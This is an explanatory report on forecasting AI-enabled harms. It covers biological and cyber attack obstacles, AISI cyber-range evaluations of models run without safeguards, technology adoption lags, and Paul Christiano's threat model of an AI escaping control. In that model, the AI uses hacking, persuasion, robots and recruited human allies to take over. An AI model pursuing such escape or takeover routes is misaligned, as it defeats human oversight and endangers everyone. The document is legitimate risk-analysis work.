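After an attacker chooses a target and a method, practical obstacles can still stop the attack. An AI system can make success more likely by providing information and advice, but it can't directly supply everything else an attacker needs, such as hands-on skill, materials, money, infrastructure and secrecy. Some attacks also require a team that works well together, and a criminal who has broken into a company still has to turn that access into a payment.

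For each of these obstacles, the analyst estimates the chance that an attacker gets past it, given that the attacker got past the earlier ones. The best evidence is an experiment in which some people try to get past the obstacle with AI and others try without it. If such an experiment isn't possible, the analyst has to study past attempts or ask specialists how much time and money it takes to get past the obstacle.

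### Obstacles that affect one another

Giving each obstacle a separate percentage can be misleading, because removing one often changes the others. For example, AI advice that reduces the number of people or the time a plot needs can also make it harder to detect, even if the advice isn't about secrecy. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance per month of giving it away. Five people working for a year have about a 55% chance of staying undetected. That chance rises to about 89% if AI advice lets one person do the work of all five in the same year, or to about 86% if it lets the five finish in three months.

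The lone attacker may also face a new obstacle in managing AI agents. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that "orchestration", roughly how well actors direct and combine the AI's work, has replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk actors. If that is right, an analyst who lowers the estimated skill obstacle for cybercriminals should add one for orchestration.

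Money is hard to treat as a separate step because it buys equipment, time and other people's skills. An analyst who has already given a rich group better chances on the steps that require these shouldn't raise its chances again for being rich.

How many break-ins a gang can turn into payments depends partly on how many victims it can negotiate with. Suppose a gang breaks into 100 companies a year but has only enough people to negotiate with 40 of them. An analyst might record that 40% of break-ins lead to negotiations. If AI then doubled the break-ins to 200, an analyst using that rate would predict 80 negotiations, but the gang could still manage only 40. It would gain from the extra break-ins only by choosing richer victims. An AI system that handled the negotiations could raise the number from 40 to 100 without any additional break-ins.

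### The whole-chain argument about biological weapons

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that researchers were paying too much attention to information and too little to the rest of the attack. They described a chain that runs from a harmful intention, through an idea and biological data, to a live organism and its release. Language models mainly help with the early steps of finding information and making plans. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and practical training. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

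The experiments that Peppin and colleagues reviewed covered only the early part of the chain. RAND scored attack plans in a study with 45 participants, and OpenAI tested 100 people, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Neither found that adding a language model to internet access made a statistically significant difference. An earlier study had concluded that chatbots could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Peppin and colleagues judged that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack.

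Their argument is a good reason to expect a low chance of success, but it doesn't show that AI adds little to that chance. Suppose 20% of would-be attackers can find the information they need, and 0.1% of those overcome every other obstacle, for an overall chance of 0.02%. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.08%, which is still very low but four times as high. The increase would be smaller if the people who needed AI to find the information failed more often in the laboratory, and larger if AI also helped them there.

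The small studies could also have missed a real effect. Peppin and colleagues draw no conclusions about future models, and say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk. Several of them worked for Cohere, a language model developer, so they had a commercial interest in the question. But the group also included Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism.

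### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking information from a language model to the later steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that link in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti, whose estimates of terrorist intent appear above, was a senior author.

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that represented steps in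 making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
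| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells: actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between five people and four. The difference in growing cells was larger, but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it, and this difference was statistically significant.

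Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

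In the same model, AI made people an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.4 to each of three steps would give a higher figure, about 2.7 times. One possible reason for the lower estimate is that people who need AI to get through one task are less likely to manage the next.

At 21 of 22 stages, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had succeeded, and the AI group grew cells about six days sooner on average. Such gains could matter in a real attack even if they didn't matter by the end of the trial, because Righetti's estimates suggest that most would-be attackers give up within a few months.

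Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers about the DNA task, and novices may not know enough to notice such errors or to ask the right questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

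The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests in mid-2025 did not lead to a large improvement in what novices could do in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence of no improvement. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial also doesn't show what 2026 models can do. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have already reduced such errors. Users may also have become more skilled. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Until a similar trial tests current models, an analyst who starts from the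 1.4 estimate should allow for a considerably wider range, especially upward.

The completion rates of 5% to 7% would be far too high as an estimate of a novice's chance of carrying out an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Participants also didn't need to hide their work. Adding these obstacles would lower the chance of success both with and without AI. The ratio between the two chances would change only if the obstacles reduced them by different proportions, for example because AI helped people overcome some of the obstacles.

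### Aum Shinrikyo

An analyst can study obstacles that a trial can't include by looking at what stopped real groups. The most informative case is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that had scientists among its members and wanted to kill on a large scale. It turned to sarin after its biological weapons failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological programme as the most extensive one by a non-state group to be discovered so far.

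According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the anthrax strains bought by the cult Aum Shinrikyo were harmless, and its spraying equipment kept failing. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) studied the programme in detail in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewing former members, including prisoners on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, says that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe.

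The cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. An analyst who looked only at the biological programme would have concluded from its practical failures that the cult was fairly harmless.

The case also shows why an analyst shouldn't treat repeated attempts as independent. Seven independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a group about a 52% chance of at least one success. But if the group used the same harmless strain every time, its chance would be zero however often it tried. Someone who pointed out the mistake could improve all of the group's later attempts.

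AI might have helped with some of the cult's problems more than others. The cult used a harmless strain partly because it lacked knowledge, and a good adviser might have noticed the mistake, but would find it harder to supply the hands-on feel that Danzig describes. The cult's failure is therefore evidence that these obstacles were serious in the 1990s, but not that they would stop a similar group with today's AI.

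Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult Aum Shinrikyo, so a committed organisation may not give up at the same rate as lone plotters. However, NTI, an American security organisation, points out that there are very few cases to analyse. An analyst can use Aum Shinrikyo to check whether a scenario includes the right obstacles, but one group's history can't provide a reliable percentage for any of them.

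### Finding the bottlenecks in a cyberattack

There are far more cyberattacks to study. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They used these and other incident records to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They then looked for the bottlenecks, the phases that are most difficult or expensive for attackers.

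As part of this work, ten of Google's security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onward, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, they estimated the money and the days of work that a typical Google cyber expert would need without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of the total resources.

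| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Preparing the malicious tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivering them | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installing the tools | 2 | 3.2% |
| Setting up remote control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Achieving the final aim | 5 | 17.6% |

AI help matters most at a bottleneck. If AI cut the cost of preparing tools by 90%, an attack with these average shares would cost about a third less. The same cut in the cost of installing them would save only about 3%. An analyst who knew only that AI had made one phase 90% cheaper therefore couldn't tell how much cheaper the whole attack had become.

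The bottlenecks also change as costs fall. After the 90% saving on tools, exploiting a weakness would make up about 14% of the smaller total and delivery about 12%, so both would count as bottlenecks. Further help with preparing tools would then save very little, while help with studying the target would matter more than before.

However, a phase that takes more effort isn't necessarily more likely to fail. An attacker might spend months on a phase that almost always succeeds, then fail at one that takes an afternoon. The 13 attacks were also famous because they got so far, so they are a poor guide to the obstacles that stop most attackers completely. Work that takes a Google expert little effort may be impossible for an ordinary criminal. And the final aim in these cases was usually to steal data or cause damage, so the effort estimates don't show how hard it is to turn access into money.

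Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, and they judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion was reasonable for one model in early 2025, but it soon became a poor guide to what the best models could do.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on longer attacks against simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

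Progress continued quickly. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

These results estimate the chance of success under easier conditions than many attackers would face. The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. Its designers had built in a route to full control. The models also began with access to the network, so the test did not cover how an attacker would get in.

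Whether failure carries a penalty matters especially when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each try. With 20 independent tries against an undefended network, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of alerting defenders who permanently shut the attacker out, the overall chance falls to about 18%. An analyst would therefore greatly misjudge the risk by applying the 88% figure to a well-defended company or the 10% figure to an undefended one.

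AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median computing cost of $168. For an attacker with access to such a model, expert labour and money would not be much of an obstacle on a network like this one.

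Zero Energy addressed one weakness of the earlier tests by making the models find their own routes. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that it still had no human defence team, and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders is therefore a strong reason for caution in applying the results to large banks, but a weaker one for small companies with nobody watching their networks.

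### Giving each obstacle a date

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. An analyst relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have put the chance of success near zero, though the next models succeeded every time.

Sudden changes like this are likely when a task has many necessary steps. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it completes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time. A small improvement at each step can therefore remove an obstacle that had seemed reliable. The average number of steps completed can give earlier warning than the number of complete successes.

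Restricted access to the best models is another obstacle that can disappear over time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes AISI's finding that recent open-weight models perform similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

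Results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show why an analyst should track abilities separately. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, reports that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, about four months after the first success by any model. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. On a separate test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

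That second weakness may not protect many victims if attackers can get around it. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC as saying that recent AI-run attacks had exploited no new vulnerabilities.

Each estimate should therefore include the date of its evidence and a condition for revising it. An analyst might keep a list like this one:

| Obstacle | Latest evidence | Revise the estimate if |
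|---|---|---|
| Novices' laboratory skill | Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models: no clear increase in completed core tasks | A trial with newer models finds a clear increase, or machines take over much of the manual work |
| Materials and a laboratory | Peppin and colleagues, December 2024: few people have the skills and access | Suppliers or commercial laboratories weaken their checks on customers |
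| Taking over a hardened network without defenders | AISI, December 2026: two models succeeded in every completed run | Cheaper or open-weight models can do the same |
| Evading an active security team | Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tested this | A model completes a range where defenders respond |

The analyst can also account for the chance that an obstacle will weaken during the forecast period. Suppose a step now has a 5% chance of success, and there is a 30% chance that a new model will raise this to 60% halfway through the year. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average chance of success is about 13%. The estimate would be 5% if the analyst ignored the possible new model, and 60% if the analyst assumed it was already available.

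## Accounting for adoption, defence and delay

Even when AI removes an attacker's obstacles, harm may not follow at once, and some harms involve no attacker. Companies take time to buy AI systems and reorganise their work around them, and regulators take time to approve the systems for dangerous jobs. Defenders take time to repair weaknesses, and governments take time to decide what to do. These delays are forms of societal friction, and they affect how large a harm is and when it happens. An analyst can't treat them simply as protection, because slow defenders and slow governments help the attacker.

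### Who has to be using the AI

Adoption lag is the time between when a capability arrives and when enough people use it to matter for the scenario. "Enough" may mean most of the economy or a single group.

| Scenario | Who must be using the AI | Delay that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Employers across the economy | Reorganising work |
| AI systems that run power grids fail together | Grid operators | Safety testing and approval |
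| AI-assisted fraud costs victims billions | Many criminals | Criminals learning to use the tools |
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | One group | Getting a capable model, then waiting for an attempt to succeed |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | The developer | Building such a system |

An analyst can sort scenarios by asking whether the harm could still happen if no ordinary business had ever bought an AI system. The first two harms could not, but the other three could. A slow rise in business use is therefore reassuring about AI-run power grids but has very little bearing on pathogens. The terrorist in Stephen Casper's pre-mortem needs only one open-weight or poorly protected model, however few companies have bought AI systems.

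Some scenarios belong to both kinds. A hacker who wants to poison a city by taking over the AI system at its waterworks can act alone, but only after the waterworks has installed one. Slow adoption by the waterworks therefore delays the harm.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for long delays comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They separate four things that people often run together:

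- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes to firms, laws and social norms.

A capability test measures progress in invention. The later stages have their own speeds, and faster invention does not automatically speed them up.

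Electrification is the main precedent. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July, describes how factories once ran on a single large steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first swapped the steam engine for an electric one and changed nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects a similar adaptation to AI and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering, where people took up AI tools early.

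Friction is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these uses relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Hospitals learned the need for caution from a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly repeated what the doctor already knew.

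Unreliability is another reason for delay. Suppose an AI agent gets 70% of tasks right. It may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a business can use it for those and leave the rest to people. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it close to useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team then measured reliability separately in models released over roughly two years by three leading companies, and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

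This is a strong case for long lags in the first two scenarios in the table. It is much less useful for judging unlikely disasters, as its authors acknowledge. They describe what they consider the median outcome and did not try to attach probabilities to it. Narayanan also limits the framework to a world without a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Someone could accept the whole essay as a description of the most likely future and still think there was a 10% chance of much faster change.

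### What the adoption figures measure

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and by July it had reached about 22%. In August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI, according to a dashboard of Census data kept by the writer Dror Poleg.

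Individuals report much more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that report using AI with a survey in which about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. But people can use AI without relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

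Figures in the business series from before and after November 2025 are also not directly comparable. That month, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The old question gave a figure of around 9% in mid-2025. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have doubled in about five months, but much of the jump came from the new wording. Adoption was still growing quickly under the old question alone, and Allen reports that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

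Firms' own plans have been a reasonable guide to their AI use six months later. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI by the summer, and about that many were. Around the end of the year, 22% expected to be using it within six months, which is close to the July figure.

Longer forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of American firms using AI will reach half in early 2031 if it keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, but in the spring of 2029 if it keeps rising by the same proportion. Eight months of data are not enough to tell which path adoption is following.

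Adoption by 50% of firms is also not a threshold for any particular harm, because a company counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. For the power-grid scenario, an analyst needs to know how many grid operators let an AI system control equipment without a person's approval. That number could still be close to zero when the Census figure passes 50%.

### Objections to slow diffusion

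*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. The essay could still be true, so the objections that matter here are about speed.

Consumers took up AI very quickly. They can use a chatbot without new facilities, and employees can use one at work before their employer has a policy on it. The figures on working hours are a fair response to this where the harm depends on the economy reorganising itself, but a weaker one where light use is enough. A person who asks a chatbot for advice once a month barely affects productivity statistics, but a manipulative model could still influence that person.

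A more serious objection for misuse is that criminals need no procurement process. A hospital has to satisfy its lawyers, insurers and staff before it lets an AI agent work on patient records, whereas a gang of five can change its methods in an afternoon. Unreliability also holds criminals back less. An agent that fails at random 30% of the time is unacceptable in a hospital, but a fraudster who used it on 1,000 victims would still get 700 payments. Unreliability protects people mainly from attacks in which a single failure raises the alarm.

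The phishing reports of 2023 suggest that criminals don't adopt everything right away. An analyst should give attackers their own adoption lag, probably shorter than that of businesses, rather than use the Census figures.

The most direct objection to the precedent is that AI may speed up its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory or retrain the workers, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and answer the staff's questions about it. Narayanan replies that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work in software engineering to begin with, and that AI is shrinking that third. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it, and he thinks those parts may even be growing.

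On that account, if a project takes 12 months and AI eliminates the four months of coding, the project still takes eight. But if AI also did half of the remaining work, it would take four. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep making the decisions and delivering the work themselves. Competition gives them a reason not to, because a bank that insists on eight months of human work may lose customers to one that doesn't.

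According to *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Conditions like this are worth including in a scenario because they concern a product people can use rather than a test score.

### A takeover that begins inside an AI company

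In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto about a danger that hardly depends on AI adoption. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people, even presidents, have no effective way to stop them.

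Christiano's route to that outcome starts with companies using AI to automate AI research. He has said that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). On a podcast soon afterwards, he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Such a system might then use hacking, persuasion, new weapons or commandeered robots. This scenario does not require organisations such as hospitals or banks to adopt AI.

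Christiano thinks recent progress makes this urgent. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the data are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past six to 12 months. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he pointed to mathematics, where he believes AI produced more advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way, but acknowledged that it is messier and depends more on computing power.

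An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, which covers technology and the environment, took a very different line the same month. Its writers had spent years arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they saw familiar mistakes in the debate about AI. The essay contrasts how technologies spread and combine in the real world with the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets" and science fiction. The writers ask people who predict a catastrophe to examine the actual pathway to it, and they expect that new risks will usually look a lot like old ones.

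One of its examples is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a route because there are too few working warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly manufacture huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI system able to commandeer factories for the gases could not also make more warheads. This is a good criticism whatever one thinks of the conclusion, because if a scenario builder lets an AI system overcome an obstacle on one route, the same obstacle should not stop it on another.

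The essay is less convincing when it turns to the year's incidents. It points out that every prominent case involved models in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. That is reassuring about the products, but Christiano's scenario begins in training and testing, so these incidents are evidence about the stage that worries him. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow diffusion, evidently take the incidents seriously too. In September they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay of more than 13,000 words that they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

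Christiano's scenario also involves friction, but in a different form. Narayanan argues that an AI system that improves itself would not automatically be able to transform the world, because the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years. An AI system trying to take power would also face bottlenecks, such as building robots or getting people to cooperate. But it would not have to prove that its weapons were safe, and it could begin a cyberattack without building anything physical.

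Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and both figures assume similar behaviour by developers, they imply about a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. Someone who accepted the one in three, but believed that outside bottlenecks would prevent a takeover 97% of the time, would put the risk at 1%. That person would disagree with Christiano about friction rather than the pace of AI research.

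Christiano also says that such figures are not based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable cases, so they are one well-informed person's judgement. Other informed people differ. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. An analyst who recorded only that median would miss the 20% chance of a very fast path, which matters most for a takeover scenario.

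### When the defenders are slow

So far, friction has mostly delayed harm. It has the opposite effect when it delays the people trying to prevent or limit the damage.

Software repairs are the simplest case. When a company publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose every organisation takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. Each organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to two days, the exposure rises to 28 days. If the organisations then use AI to install fixes in five days, it falls to three.

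The order in which the two sides adopt AI therefore matters as much as the outcome once both have adopted it. Suppose there are ten such flaws a year, attackers adopt the new tools in January, and defenders follow a year later. An organisation's exposure rises from 100 days a year to 280 while only attackers have the tools, then falls to 30 once defenders have them too. An analyst who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that AI had reduced exposure, and would miss the year in which it nearly tripled.

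Organisations can be slow to install fixes even when the danger is well known. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. The attack came two months later and still disrupted hospitals across England because many computers did not have the fix. Defenders had even less time in October 2026. *AI #191*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reports that a leak exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, a day before the fix was due. Zvi thought many small, neglected sites would probably never recover.

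A scenario that assumes everyone will repair their systems faster should allow for some of those repairs going wrong. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, there was another rise in November in computer failures that operators insisted were not cyberattacks, and some operators blamed the need to install fixes quickly.

Restrictions on AI models delay defenders as well as attackers. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* for broad access because people need capable AI to secure their own systems. He is right that a small water company gains nothing from a model it isn't allowed to use. But access only helps defenders who have the staff to act on what the model finds, and an attacker needs just one organisation that lacks them. A few months of restricted access could reduce harm if the owners of important systems got the model first and used the time to repair them, but would achieve little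 if nobody made repairs.

Public decisions may be slower still. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI system trying to escape control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between them. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, the government or the technology companies. In a fast-moving incident, delay caused by that confusion could greatly increase the harm. For example, if malicious software infects 1,000 computers on the first day and the total doubles daily, it will have infected 32,000 after five days of doubling. Three more days of argument before the authorities stop it would raise the total to 256,000.

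Early preparation can reduce the damage even if nobody predicts the attack. A hospital that can work on paper for a week will lose less in a cyberattack, whether a criminal or an AI system is behind it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this kind of resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks, and have started a research organisation to work on it. If they are right, analysts should be wary of assuming that society will adapt in time. For a particular scenario, it is better to find out whether the likely victims have tested their backups and how long their last recovery took.

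### Working out a date

For a scenario that depends on one capable attacker, the timing comes down to a sum:

Date of harm = date of capability + access lag + adoption lag + waiting time for a successful attempt

The access lag is the time before the attacker can get hold of a capable enough model. For attackers who rely on open-weight models, a starting estimate is the four to seven months by which those models have recently trailed closed ones. The lag could be zero if the attacker can misuse the original model or steal it. Christiano particularly fears theft, because a company that paused work on a dangerous system would lose much of the benefit of pausing if someone else were already running a copy. The adoption lag here is the time the attacker needs to learn what the model can do and build it into a plan.

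The wait for a successful attack is usually the longest part of the delay, and its length is a matter of chance. Suppose attackers make 0.5 attempts a year and each has a 10% chance of success. They will then succeed 0.05 times a year on average, or once every 20 years. If the rate stays constant and successes occur independently, the chance of at least one success within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*). The chance is 22% within five years and reaches 50% at about 14 years, which is the median wait.

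Suppose the capability arrives in January 2027, and attackers need six months to get the model and another 18 months to learn to use it. Attempts then begin in January 2029, so only three of the first five years carry any risk. The chance of harm by January 2032 falls from 22% to 14%, and the median date moves from late 2040 to late 2042. Quoting only the median would hide the chance of much earlier harm, which is about 5% in the first year of attempts.

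A constant rate is often a poor assumption. Better models may raise both the chance of success and the number of people who try, while better defences may lower both. The next table gives the chance of at least one success in the five years after the capability arrives, starting from the same 0.05 a year. A two-year lag may postpone the whole pattern, if the rate starts to change only when attackers begin. Alternatively, the rate may keep changing during the lag, because AI companies and defenders keep working while attackers are still learning.

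| Yearly rate of success | No lag | Two-year lag postpones the pattern | Rate keeps changing during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.05 | 22% | 14% | 14% |
| Rises by half each year | 48% | 21% | 41% |
| Doubles each year | 79% | 30% | 75% |
| Doubles once, then halves each year as defenders catch up | 21% | 18% | 8% |

If the rate doubles every year, including during the delay, the delay reduces the risk very little, because it removes the two safest years and leaves the three most dangerous ones. If defenders are catching up, the same delay cuts the risk by more than half, because attackers start after the most dangerous years have passed. An analyst estimating the effect of a delay therefore has to consider what attackers and defenders will each do during it.

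The analyst also has to check that a rising rate is possible. With 0.5 attempts a year, the rate of success cannot exceed 0.5, even if every attempt succeeds. The third row reaches 0.8 in the fifth year, so it makes sense only if attempts also become more frequent. If attempts stayed at 0.5 a year, the rate would stop at 0.5, and the 79% would fall to 71%.

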